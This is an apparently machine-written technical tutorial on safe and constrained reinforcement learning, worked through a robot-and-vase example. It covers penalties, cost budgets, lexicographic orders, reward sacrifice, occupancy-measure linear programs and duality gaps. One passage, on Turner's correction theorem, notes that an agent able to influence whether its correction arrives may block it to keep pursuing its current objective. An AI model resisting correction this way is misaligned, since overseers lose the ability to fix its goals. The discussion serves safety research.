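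Vamplew and colleagues also raise two practical objections to combining the rewards into one. First, an agent's behaviour can change abruptly as the reward weights change. In their own work on side effects, tuning a single-reward agent to be safe was sometimes much harder than tuning one with separate rewards. Second, an agent trained on a combined reward has to learn a new policy when its owner's priorities change, whereas an agent that keeps the objectives separate can reuse what it has learned about each. They admit that keeping the objectives separate takes more computation.

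The reply looks right about safety limits. Silver and colleagues' remark about weighted combinations is true, but a limit is not a weighted combination. The alternatives also have problems. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that could express everything the others could and was also straightforward to optimise.

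### A prohibition on every run

As the robot's lottery showed, a budget on expected cost does not limit the harm on any single run. For a self-driving car, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain argue, even one collision is unacceptable. Their alternative looks at whole runs. Let $S_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of safe states and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. For a run with steps 0 to $T$, the requirement is

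$$\Pr\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is a prohibition, so the two-route robot can only take the detour. They call safety on every possible run ambitious and instead require safety with high probability.

A designer can approximate this requirement with a budget on the expected share of unsafe steps. Suppose a run has 100 steps and at most 1% of runs may contain an unsafe one. Every unsafe run has at least one unsafe step, so it is enough to keep the expected share below 0.01/100, or 0.0001. But a policy that is unsafe for 50 steps in 1% of runs, and safe otherwise, has an expected share of 0.005. It meets the original requirement but has 50 times the budgeted share. The budget therefore guarantees the original requirement but may rule out policies with higher reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove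 that the reward lost in this way is at most about $\varepsilon$ times the budget's Lagrange multiplier, if the policy class can represent any policy. The two requirements become the same as $\varepsilon$ reaches zero.

This suggests a case in which a fixed penalty does work. Cost is never negative, so an average of zero means that every run with a positive probability has zero cost. With finitely many states and actions, if some policy has zero cost, a large enough penalty weight makes all the optimal policies harmless. It is hard to know how large the weight must be, because rarer accidents require larger weights. If the shortcut broke the vase only once in a thousand runs, its expected cost would be 0.001 and the weight would have to be above 2,000 instead of 2. Designers can avoid searching for a weight by enforcing the prohibition outside the reward, with a safety filter that replaces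 forbidden actions before the agent carries them out.

### A priority order

A priority order avoids having to choose a price or a budget, but the designer has to decide which objective comes first.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, put the task first. The designer sets a slack $\delta$, which is the most task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. If $J_r^*$ is the reward of the unconstrained optimum, the problem is

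$$\min_\pi J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge J_r^* - \delta$$

This version limits how much reward the robot can give up but sets no limit on harm. With a slack of 1, the robot must earn at least 9, so the safest policy takes the shortcut half the time. With a slack of 1.5, it takes the shortcut 25% of the time, and with a slack of 2, it always takes the detour. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the appeal of slack with the instruction "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". A person can give this instruction without knowing how fast the journey can be.

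*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If avoiding the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer some dirt. Time and cleaning have different units, so it would be hard to choose how much weight to give each. The agent does not know about the rug in advance and learns the penalty from human feedback or by exploring.

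The planner uses the slack $\delta$ to limit the loss in each state. It keeps only the actions whose long-run task value is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best, then chooses the one with the least side effect. Losses of that size at every step add up to at most $\delta$. The limit can rule out actions that the total slack would cover. At $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, a slack of 10 allows a loss of 0.5 per decision, so the planner rejects a single detour that gives up 2 points of the owner's reward.

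Saisubramanian and colleagues also compute the smallest slack that allows the agent to avoid all side effects. They find the best task reward, disable every action that causes a side effect, find the best reward again and take the difference. For the robot this is $10 - 8 = 2$. If disabling those actions makes the task impossible, the slack is infinite. They note that their method uses all the slack it is given, even when the last part prevents very little harm. They also limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, which is essential because the agent will cause a harm if no policy within the slack avoids it.

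*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies its method with safety as the first objective, so the agent minimises cost and uses the task reward only to choose among the minimum-cost policies. For the robot, the detour and standing idle both have zero cost, so it takes the detour, which has the higher reward. It earns 8 rather than 8.5 because it never uses a cost allowance. This formulation suits a designer who wants as little harm as possible but does not know how little is attainable.

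One of their algorithms learns a separate estimate of long-run value for each objective. In each state, it discards the actions whose safety value is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best, and then picks the remaining action with the highest task value. They prove that it converges to the right policy if:

- the states and actions are finite and the rewards bounded;
- future rewards are discounted, or every run ends;
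- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking learning rates;
- $\tau$ is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions.

The last condition presumably does not apply to exact ties, because the task reward would otherwise have no effect. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition before training. They show that for any tolerance $\tau$, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so a tolerance of 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ could lose a full point of safety.

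Their other algorithms, which train the policy by gradient steps, first find the best attainable safety score $k$. They then use Lagrange multipliers to maximise task reward subject to a safety score of at least $k - \tau$. The limit in this constraint comes from training instead of from the designer. None of the algorithms guarantees safety while the agent is still learning.

Two of their experiments show how a safety-first order can go wrong. In a gridworld with unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction one time in ten, the safest algorithm was lexicographic and earned no reward. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver, but all of them learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a worrying result for a safety requirement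 because an agent that could not learn to avoid crashes still pursued the task.

### Rare catastrophes

One difference between these requirements is hard to see when the harm is as small as a broken vase, and it matters more when the harm is large. Suppose the robot can also go through the kitchen. This route earns a reward of 10 and leaves the vase alone, but once in 10,000 deliveries the robot knocks over a candle and burns the house down. If the designer counts the fire as 1,000 broken vases, the kitchen route has an expected cost of 0.1.

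| Requirement | Best policy | Task reward | Chance of fire per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 3 | Kitchen | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cost at most 0.25 | Kitchen | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No harm on any run | Detour | 8 | 0 |
| Harm on at most 0.1% of runs | Kitchen | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Task first, slack 1 | Kitchen half the time, detour half the time | 9 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Safety first, no tolerance | Detour | 8 | 0 |

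The weight of 3 was enough to protect the vase, but it would have to be above 20 to protect the house. The budget and the 0.1% rule both allow the robot to take the risk on every delivery. The 0.1% rule would allow this even if the fire counted as a million vases, because it counts harmful runs regardless of how bad they are.

The designer could raise the cost of the fire. With a budget of 0.25, a cost of 10,000 would let the robot take the kitchen route on at most one delivery in four. Any finite cost still permits some chance of fire. The designer could also try to make the agent risk-averse, so that it prefers a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the reward for each step cannot in general achieve this. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, any new reward that ranks all possible runs in the same order as the old one only rescales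 the totals and shifts them by a constant, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged.

Under the prohibition and the safety-first order, the robot delivers the box without starting a fire only because the detour has no risk. If the detour had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire, both requirements would make the robot stand idle and earn no reward. To get the box delivered, the owner would then have to accept some chance of fire and say how much.

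## What "without sacrificing reward" means

Turner writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that attainable utility preservation works in complex environments "without sacrificing performance on the intended task". A reward sacrifice is the task reward of a comparison policy minus that of the safe policy. At least four policies could serve as the comparison, and the same safe policy can lose reward relative to one but not the others.

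### Four comparisons

With a budget of 0.25, the two-route robot's best safe policy is the lottery, which takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns 8.5.

The unconstrained optimum always takes the shortcut and earns 10, which is 1.5 more than the lottery earns. This loss depends only on the environment, the cost measure and the budget, so better training cannot reduce it.

The lottery sacrifices no reward relative to the best safe policy, because it is that policy. *CSPO* (2026) defines the aim of safe reinforcement learning as the highest return among the policies that meet the cost limits. A trained policy that earns less than this has missed reward that the limits allowed. The comparison only makes sense for policies that meet the limits, since a robot that always takes the shortcut earns 1.5 more than the best safe policy by ignoring the limit.

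In a complicated environment nobody knows either optimum, so experimenters usually compare against a second agent trained on the task reward alone, with the same algorithm and number of steps. Suppose this second agent is still learning when training stops, and it stands idle on 15% of runs and takes the shortcut on the rest. It earns $0.85 \times 10 = 8.5$, so by this comparison the lottery again sacrifices nothing. The alignment tax, the loss of general ability that safety training causes in a language model, is a loss of this third kind.

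The last comparison uses the reward the designer intended. Suppose the designer wanted to subtract 4 points for a broken vase but forgot to include this in the reward. Under the intended reward, the robot that always takes the shortcut earns $10 - 4 = 6$, while the lottery earns $8.5 - 0.25 \times 4 = 7.5$.

| Comparison | Comparison policy earns | Lottery earns | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
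| Best safe policy | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Same training without safety | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Unconstrained optimum, scored on the intended reward | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

Simple arithmetic connects the first three rows. Let $J_r^*$ be the reward of the unconstrained optimum and $J_r^*(d)$ the reward of the best safe policy at budget $d$. If $\pi_{\text{plain}}$ is the policy trained without safety and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ the one trained with it, then

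$$J_r(\pi_{\text{plain}}) - J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}}) = \big[J_r^* - J_r^*(d)\big] + \big[J_r^*(d) - J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})\big] - \big[J_r^* - J_r(\pi_{\text{plain}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the reward that the budget rules out, the second is the shortfall of the safe training, and the third is the shortfall of the ordinary training. For the robot they are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, so the sacrifice is zero. An experiment may therefore find no sacrifice because the budget rules out no reward, or because the safe agent was compared with one that had learned the task badly.

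### The trade-off curve

The function $J_r^*(d)$, drawn for every budget, is the trade-off curve. For the robot it takes only a few steps to derive:

1. A policy takes the shortcut with probability $p$, takes the detour with probability $q$, and stands idle otherwise. It earns $10p + 8q$ at an expected cost of $p$.
2. Replacing idling with the detour adds 8 points and no cost, so the best policy never idles. This leaves $q = 1 - p$ and a reward of $8 + 2p$.
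3. Reward rises with $p$, so the robot should take the shortcut as often as the budget allows, which means $p = d$ up to a budget of 1.

The curve is therefore

$$J_r^*(d) = \begin{cases} 8 + 2d & \text{for } 0 \le d \le 1 \\ 10 & \text{for } d > 1 \end{cases}$$

At a budget of 0.25, the reward is 8.5, which is 1.5 less than the unconstrained optimum. The sacrifice is 2 at a budget of 0, and there is none at a budget of 1 or more.

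The slope of the curve is the extra reward per unit of permitted side effect, which here is 2 points per vase. If the owner raises the budget from 0.25 to 0.35, the robot is expected to break about 10 more vases and earn about 20 more points over 100 deliveries. The slope is closely related to the Lagrange multiplier, which *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses to bound how much the best reward can rise when the constraint is relaxed.

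In most problems, the slope changes with the budget. Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the vase, which earns 9.5 and breaks the vase one time in four. The curve then rises from 8 to 9.5 as the budget goes from 0 to 0.25, a slope of 6, and from 9.5 to 10 as the budget goes from 0.25 to 1, a slope of about 0.67.

This flattening is general. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, call the curve the perturbation function and prove that it is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the budget grows. If a coin toss at the start of each run chooses between the best policies for two different budgets, the expected cost and expected reward are each halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for the halfway budget must earn at least that much reward. (Their proof finds a single policy with the same averages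 that randomizes at each step.) So tightening a budget that is already strict sacrifices at least as much reward per unit as tightening a loose one.

The argument depends on allowing random policies. If the owner of the original two-route robot doesn't let it choose a route at random, the curve stays at 8 for every budget below 1 and jumps to 10 at 1. The sacrifice at a budget of 0.25 is then 2 instead of 1.5.

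### When the sacrifice is zero

A budget sacrifices nothing against the unconstrained optimum exactly when some reward-maximising policy already meets it:

$$J_r^*(d) = J_r^* \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \min\big\{J_c(\pi) : J_r(\pi) = J_r^*\big\} \le d$$

If a reward-maximising policy stays within the budget, no safe policy can earn more, so it is also the best safe policy. Conversely, if the best safe policy earns as much as the unconstrained optimum, it is a reward-maximising policy within the budget. Both directions assume that the optimal policies exist. For the robot, the only reward-maximising policy has a cost of 1, so the condition fails for every budget below 1.

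Suppose instead that the detour is as quick as the shortcut and also earns 10. The robot can then avoid the vase on every run without losing reward. But training on task reward alone would not make it do so, because every mixture of the two routes earns 10 and the gradient is zero. The designer still has to penalize the shortcut's side effect, and any positive penalty weight makes the detour the best choice.

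*AI Safety* (Krakovna, 2018), an article for general readers, makes this case sound normal. It describes a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective, such as breaking a vase that the robot could easily have gone around. However, a disruption can be unnecessary for completing a task and still raise the reward. In the box gridworld, for example, the longer route reaches the same goal with a lower score. Discounting has the same effect, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a two-step delay reduces the reward's value by about 2%. Exact ties between a harmful route and a harmless one are therefore probably rare, though the harmless route may often sacrifice little reward.

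At the other extreme, the only way to do the task causes the harm. If there is no detour, the robot can take the shortcut or stand idle, and the curve is $10d$. At a budget of 0.25, the best safe policy delivers the box a quarter of the time and earns 2.5, a sacrifice of 7.5. At a budget of 0, it never delivers the box. No training method can earn more within the same budget. The designer has to allow more harm, find the robot another route, or check whether the side-effect measure counts something it shouldn't. Under relative reachability, for example, the delivery itself counted as a side effect.

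### Optimal policies and learned policies

Researchers have disagreed about how often safety lowers task performance, and most of the disagreement concerns results on a benchmark called SafeLife. SafeLife adds an agent to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns. A separate score, which is not part of the reward, records damage to green patterns unrelated to the task.

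Turner and colleagues (2020) report that SafeLife's creators "speculated that avoiding side effects must necessarily decrease performance on the primary task". Wainwright and Eckersley's original statement in *Introducing SafeLife* (2019) is more careful. They write that penalising an agent for side effects "will necessarily reduce performance unless the explicit goals are well aligned with safety". Their technical paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), reports that the penalty "almost always" reduced performance during training. It adds that an optimal policy will sometimes avoid disruption, but that this is "far from typical".

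The summary omits the clause beginning with "unless", which informally states the zero-sacrifice condition. With that clause included, the claim is correct for optimal policies, because a constraint can only remove policies and so cannot raise the highest attainable reward. The evidence for trained agents is weaker. Wainwright and Eckersley tested one penalty, applied for every cell that changes from its starting state, and they admit that this is a poor measure of side effects. One of their pattern-building agents became so cautious that it wandered around the board and never completed its goals, though a better measure might have let it do so.

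Turner and colleagues reply that the claim "may be true for optimal policies, but not necessarily for learned policies". They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train agents on four SafeLife tasks, once on task reward alone and once with an attainable utility penalty. With the penalty, agents earned more reward on two tasks, about the same on a third and less on the fourth. The researchers suspect that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that helps an agent learn. This would be surprising, because designing a useful shaping reward usually requires knowing the task, and the penalty's auxiliary goal came from a network trained on random exploration. One result supports this explanation: on one task, agents learned faster once the penalty began than the agents without it had.

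The reply is logically sound. If the shortfall of ordinary training is larger than the other two brackets in the equation combined, the safe agent earns more, and no theorem rules this out. But the results don't quite support the thesis's "without sacrificing performance", since performance fell on one task in four. One of the two wins also depends on the choice of algorithm. On that task, the safe agent earned more than an agent trained on task reward alone with PPO, but one trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, learned more slowly and eventually earned more than both.

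Problems in learning can also make safety seem to require giving up more reward than it does. When Wainwright and Eckersley's agents only had to find the exit of a level, a slight penalty for side effects cut the share of levels they completed from 64% to 7% and made them no safer. This loss is not a necessary trade-off between reward and safety, because agents trained without the penalty did better on the task while causing about the same damage. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute it to noise from the penalty drowning out a reward that the agents seldom received.

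Wainwright and Eckersley's claim should hold up better over time. As ordinary training improves, its shortfall shrinks, and comparing a policy with the ordinary agent becomes the same as comparing it with the unconstrained optimum. Once the idling robot has learned to take the shortcut on every run, it earns 10, and the lottery's sacrifice rises from 0 to 1.5 even though the lottery hasn't changed. A finding of no sacrifice therefore needs rechecking whenever the ordinary agent improves. Turner and colleagues expect their penalty to lower task performance in some applications, which could tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

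### When the specified reward is wrong

All of this assumes that the task reward measures what the designer wants. But specifications usually have gaps, and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) predict that more capable systems will be better at finding them. Some of the reward that a safe policy gives up may therefore be reward that the designer never meant to give.

Turner's thesis describes reward design as a game with several rounds. In each round, the agent optimises the reward the designers wrote, and the designers then correct it after seeing what went wrong. The agent should do well on the correct reward over the whole game. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting its reward in the second doesn't repair the equipment.

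Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, make this precise. A human knows the true reward $R$, and the agent knows only how probable each candidate is. At some random step $t$, which the agent cannot influence, the human reveals $R$, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. The open question is what to do before that. Leaving out a constant factor, their result is that the agent should maximise

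$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^t\, V_R^*(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the candidate rewards, and $V_R^*(s_t)$ is the most the agent can still earn under the true reward from the state it has reached. The first term covers the time before the correction, and the second covers the time after it.

Suppose that after the delivery, the owner tells the robot what else matters, and there is an even chance that the owner wants flowers in the vase, which is worth 6 points. Without discounting, the shortcut earns 10 points now and nothing later. The detour earns 8 now and an average of 3 later, for a total of 11. The detour therefore earns 2 points less on the specified reward but 1 point more overall.

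The balance depends on when the correction comes. If the human has a fixed probability $q$ of revealing the reward at each step, the agent can solve an ordinary decision process with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-q)\,\bar{R}(s) + q\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^*(s)\big]$$

and a discount factor of $(1-q)\gamma$. When a correction is likely to come soon, keeping options open counts for more. If none ever comes, the agent can do no better than maximise $\bar{R}$.

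The researchers tested the idea in two gridworlds, the one with the box and another in which a person paces across the agent's path. One agent followed the best policy for the specified reward, which was 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere. The other trained with the attainable utility penalty. After 10 steps, the researchers scored each agent on what it had earned under a hidden reward and on the most it could still earn. When the hidden reward was 1 for the goal and −2 for the side effect, the agent trained with the penalty was ahead by 472 points in the first world and 495 in the second. The margins are presumably so large because the −2 recurs at every later step, which adds up to a loss of 500 points at the discount factor of 0.996.

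Those margins are weak evidence because the researchers designed the penalty to pass exactly these cases, as they more or less concede. The more informative test used 1,000 random hidden rewards. The agent with the penalty did better on 78% of them in the box world but on only 49% in the world with the person, where the median difference was −0.03. Some large wins kept the average difference there positive, at 1.22, compared with 15.59 in the box world. Turner and colleagues do not know why the two worlds differ.

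The argument also depends on how much the intended reward differs from the specified one. The lottery gives up 1.5 points to avoid breaking an average of 0.75 vases per run, so it is better than the shortcut only if the owner values a vase at more than 2 points, which is the slope of the trade-off curve. If a vase is worth 1 point, the shortcut earns 9 on the intended reward and the lottery earns 8.25, so choosing the lottery does sacrifice intended reward. The right budget is the one where the slope crosses the value the owner places on the harm. For the robot that can squeeze past the vase, the slope falls from 6 to 0.67 at a budget of 0.25. An owner who values the vase at 4 points should choose that budget, because squeezing past earns 8.5 on the intended reward, compared with 8 for the detour and 6 for the shortcut.

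A designer whose safe agent earns less reward can say that the specified reward was wrong. That claim is justified only if the designer can say how bad the harm is without looking at the result. The hidden rewards in the gridworlds provide this independent measure of harm. Outside a simulator, the designer has to estimate how probable each candidate reward is, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard.

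Their theorem also assumes that the correction arrives. An agent that can influence whether it arrives may have a reason to block it and keep pursuing its current objective, and an agent that goes too far in search of options may be hard to reach. If the correction never arrives, the owner gains nothing from the reward the agent gave up early on.

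## When a best safe policy exists

After choosing a cost measure and a budget, the designer still has to check whether any policy meets that budget. If none does, there is no best safe policy for training to find.

With a single budget, the check is an ordinary decision problem. The designer sets the task reward aside and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. The budget is feasible exactly when that cost is within it:

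$$\min_\pi J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Several budgets may be feasible one at a time but not together. Suppose the two-route robot has to deliver the box on every run, the shortcut breaks a vase, and the detour scuffs the floor. The owner allows an average of 0.4 vases and 0.4 scuffs per delivery. The robot can meet either budget alone. But if it takes the shortcut with probability $p$, it averages $p$ broken vases and $1-p$ scuffs, so the vase budget requires $p \le 0.4$ and the scuff budget requires $p \ge 0.6$, and no $p$ satisfies both. Checking several budgets at once in a larger problem requires a different way of describing policies.

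### Occupancy measures

Suppose the robot first decides whether to leave its charging station and chooses a route only if it leaves. One policy always leaves and takes the shortcut, which earns 10. Another always stays, though it would take the detour if it left, and earns 0. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss earns 5 on average. Averaging their action probabilities earns only 4.5, because the robot then leaves half the time and, when it leaves, picks each route half the time, so it takes the shortcut on a quarter of runs and the detour on another quarter. Expected reward is not linear in the action probabilities because probabilities at successive decisions multiply.

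It is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often each state and action occur together:

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

An action at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, just as its reward does, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the entries add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted sums of the entries:

$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, \nu^\pi(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, \nu^\pi(s,a)$$

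Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, since a robot cannot spend time in a room it never enters. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, the entries must satisfy one equation for each state:

$$\sum_{a} \nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nu(s,a)$$

The left side is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$. The right side adds the contribution from starting in $s'$ to the contribution from moving there from any state, including $s'$ itself.

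Conversely, any non-negative solution of these equations belongs to a policy, which one recovers by division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')}$$

In states the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action. When a coin toss picks between the two charging-station policies, the robot leaves on half the runs and takes the shortcut whenever it leaves. The division therefore gives a policy that leaves with probability 0.5 and then always takes the shortcut. This policy also earns 5.

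In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses the same division to show that an agent gains nothing by remembering its past. Any policy, even one that uses the whole history of a run, has an occupancy measure that satisfies the equations. The division turns this measure into a policy that depends only on the current state. The equations have exactly one solution for the new policy, so it has the same occupancy measure as the original policy and therefore the same reward and cost.

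### The linear program

With this description, the constrained problem becomes a linear program, which is the task of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write it out for a cost to minimise. For a reward it is:

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the equations above and} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \le d$$

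Each additional budget adds one inequality to the linear program. Standard algorithms solve linear programs efficiently and detect when no solution exists, so they can check whether any policy meets all the budgets at once. Chen, Dong and Wang point out two practical obstacles. The program requires the transition probabilities, which the designer often doesn't know, and it has one variable for every pair of state and action, which is far too many in most real environments.

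We can still use the program to show that an optimum exists. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each budget cuts off part of it. If anything is left, it is bounded and includes its surface, so a linear function reaches its maximum somewhere on it. A discounted problem with finitely many states and actions therefore has a best safe policy whenever it is feasible. If the owner instead demanded an average cost strictly below 0.25, the part of the surface where the cost is exactly 0.25 would be excluded. The robot could then always gain a little reward by moving closer to 0.25, so there would be no best policy.

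The same picture shows why the best safe policy may have to be random. A linear function on such a solid always has a maximum at a corner, and without a budget, the corners are deterministic policies. For the two-route robot, the solid is a triangle whose corners are the shortcut, the detour and idling. The budget of 0.25 cuts off the shortcut corner and creates two new corners where it crosses the triangle's edges. At both, the robot takes the shortcut a quarter of the time; otherwise it takes the detour at one and stands idle at the other. These policies earn 8.5 and 2.5 respectively, and the first, which is the lottery we have already seen, is the best corner within the budget.

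All of this assumes that reward and cost share a discount factor. If cost has its own, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, one occupancy measure no longer determines both discounted reward and discounted cost. Even checking feasibility can then be hard. Szepesvári cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that it is NP-hard for problems with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints that all have different discount factors. A designer who wants late breakages to count fully may therefore do better to raise the discount factor for both reward and cost.

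### The duality gap

Since the linear program is usually too large, most training methods use Lagrange multipliers instead. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the dual function is the highest score that any policy can reach on the combined function $L(\pi, \lambda)$ defined earlier:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) \big], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This maximum is never lower than the reward of the best safe policy, because that policy is among the candidates. Its cost is at most $d$, so the second term cannot reduce its score. Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the best safe reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best safe reward.

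For the two-route robot with a budget of 0.25, the shortcut scores $10 - 0.75\lambda$ and the detour scores $8 + 0.25\lambda$. Idling always scores 8 less than the detour, and no lottery scores more than the better of its two routes.

| Multiplier | Shortcut | Detour | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.25 | 8.25 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
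| 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The dual function reaches its minimum of 8.5 at a multiplier of 2. The best safe policy also gets a reward of 8.5, so the duality gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that this is no accident of the example. Their result needs bounded rewards and strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. For a single budget, the proof runs as follows:

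1. Mix the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets. The equations for occupancy measures are linear, so the mixture satisfies them too, and some policy has it as its occupancy measure.
2. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this single policy has the same averages as a coin toss between the other two. This completes the earlier argument that the trade-off curve is concave.
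3. By strict feasibility, some policy costs less than $d$, so the curve extends to both sides of $d$. A concave curve then has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\lambda^*$ be the slope of this line. The slope cannot be negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward.
4. Any policy $\pi$ earns at most what the curve allows for its own cost, and the curve is below the line:

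$$J_r(\pi) \le J_r^*\big(J_c(\pi)\big) \le J_r^*(d) + \lambda^* \big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

5. Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy scores more than $J_r^*(d)$ at the multiplier $\lambda^*$. So $D(\lambda^*)$ is at most $J_r^*(d)$. It is also at least $J_r^*(d)$, because the dual function is an upper bound. The gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues replace the last three steps with a general theorem from convex analysis, which also covers several constraints. Their proof works for continuous states and actions too. The result is useful because the constrained problem looks intractable when written in terms of action probabilities or network parameters, where averaging two good policies can give a worse one. The dual function is always convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and it has only one variable per constraint. However, evaluating it at a single multiplier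 requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. A zero gap also means only that the two problems have the same optimal value, and a policy that maximises the score at $\lambda^*$ may still exceed the budget.

### How large the multiplier can be

Strict feasibility also limits how large the best multiplier can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give a short proof. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose cost is below the budget by a margin $\xi$. At $\lambda^*$ it scores $J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* \xi$, and no policy scores more than $J_r^*(d)$, so

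$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r^*(d) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

For the two-route robot, the detour has a cost of 0 and leaves a margin of 0.25. The bound is $(8.5 - 8)/0.25 = 2$, which equals the correct multiplier. If the only safe policy the designer knows of is standing idle, the bound is much looser, at $8.5/0.25 = 34$. Even a loose bound helps an algorithm that searches for the multiplier, because it can confine the search to a finite range. If the designer has no estimate of the best reward, the largest possible total can be used instead. When rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy earns more than 100, so a margin of 0.25 limits the multiplier to 400. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) shows that, with several constraints, the same formula holds for each multiplier with that constraint's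 own margin.

Strict feasibility fails when the budget is 0, because no policy can cost less than nothing. The shortcut then scores $10 - \lambda$ and the detour scores 8, so the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \max(10 - \lambda,\; 8)$$

Its minimum is 8, which is also the reward of the best safe policy, so the gap is still zero. Every multiplier from 2 upwards reaches this minimum, so the set of best multipliers has no upper limit. Chen, Dong and Wang note that, more generally, a feasible problem with finite states and actions has no gap even without strict feasibility, because linear programs have no gap. Strict feasibility adds an upper limit on the best multipliers. A designer who wants zero harm therefore cannot use the formula for the search range, though in this example any sufficiently large weight works.

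With infinitely many actions, there may be no penalty weight that works. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut at a speed $x$ that it chooses between 0 and 1, earns $8 + x$, and breaks the vase with probability $x^2$. At a budget of 0, it has to choose $x = 0$ and earn 8. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, the score $8 + x - \lambda x^2$ reaches its maximum of $8 + 1/(4\lambda)$ at $x = 1/(2\lambda)$. Raising the weight brings this maximum as close to 8 as one likes, so the gap is zero, but no finite weight makes the robot completely safe. At a weight of 5, it moves at a speed of 0.1 and breaks the vase in one run out of a hundred on average.

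### Deterministic policies

If the owner forbids lotteries, the two-route robot's best feasible choice at a budget of 0.25 is the detour, which earns 8. The dual function does not change, because a deterministic policy is always among the best ones for a fixed multiplier. The lowest bound is therefore still 8.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5. This gap grows as the budget approaches the cost of the shortcut. At a budget of 0.99 the bound is 9.98, but the robot still has to take the detour, so an algorithm that reports only the dual value would overestimate what a deterministic robot can earn by 1.98.

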